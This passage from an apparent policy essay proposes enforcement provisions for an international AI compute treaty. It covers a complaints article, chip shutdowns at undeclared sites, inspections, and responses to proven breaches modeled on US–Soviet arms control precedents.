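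A duty to switch off any AI chips at the unregistered site would help in some cases. A government running a secret cluster would probably ignore the duty, but one that discovered a company's secret cluster could stop the work before finishing its own investigation. The duty would cost the mine nothing, because the mine has no AI chips. It should not apply automatically to registered sites, because a rival could then use complaints to disrupt lawful business. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, idling 15,400 chips for eight days would cost about $6 million.

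A complaints article could combine these steps:

> (1) A Party may question another Party about a site by naming the place, the date and the obligation concerned. It need not disclose its sources. (2) The other Party shall answer within five days and offer evidence that the first Party can check. Until the matter is closed, it shall preserve the site's equipment and records and, if the site is undeclared, switch off any AI chips there. (3) If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first Party may have the site inspected on 24 hours' notice, up to five times a year, without further approval. (4) The Parties shall keep the exchange private for 60 days. (5) If inspectors find an undeclared chip cluster, the host Party shall open no new data centers until it has declared the cluster or removed the chips.

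The 60-day period is a guess at how long the parties need to settle a misunderstanding before either has to defend its position in public.

### Responding to a proven breach

Paragraph 5 is modeled on the 41 late launchers, when the Soviets held back new submarines until they had dismantled the old launchers. The restriction ends when the host corrects the breach, so the host has a reason to act quickly. It also depends on the inspectors' count, not a vote. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Council must determine that a violation occurred before it can require extra monitoring, make the host give up hardware or call for sanctions. The United States or China could veto any of these measures against itself.

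Parties could still act on their own. The draft mentions trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council as steps to try before force. The Security Council would be little use against the United States or China, since both have a veto. Restrictions on chip exports are more promising where the violator depends on foreign suppliers, because they limit its ability to repeat the breach.

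Reagan responded to Soviet violations by ending US observance of the SALT limits and taking the violations into account in American weapons programs. At a special SCC session in July 1986, the United States added that it would not deploy more strategic missile warheads than the Soviet Union if the threat did not change significantly. Matching a violation can preserve a balance between arsenals, but under an agreement meant to halt dangerous training, it would produce a second dangerous model. The injured party should therefore suspend benefits such as chip sales before it suspends its own limits.

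Removing the chips does not undo a finished training run. The host can promise to delete the model, but nobody can confirm that it has deleted every copy. The other parties would have to assume that the model still exists and ask for closer monitoring of the host's remaining clusters, where it could run.
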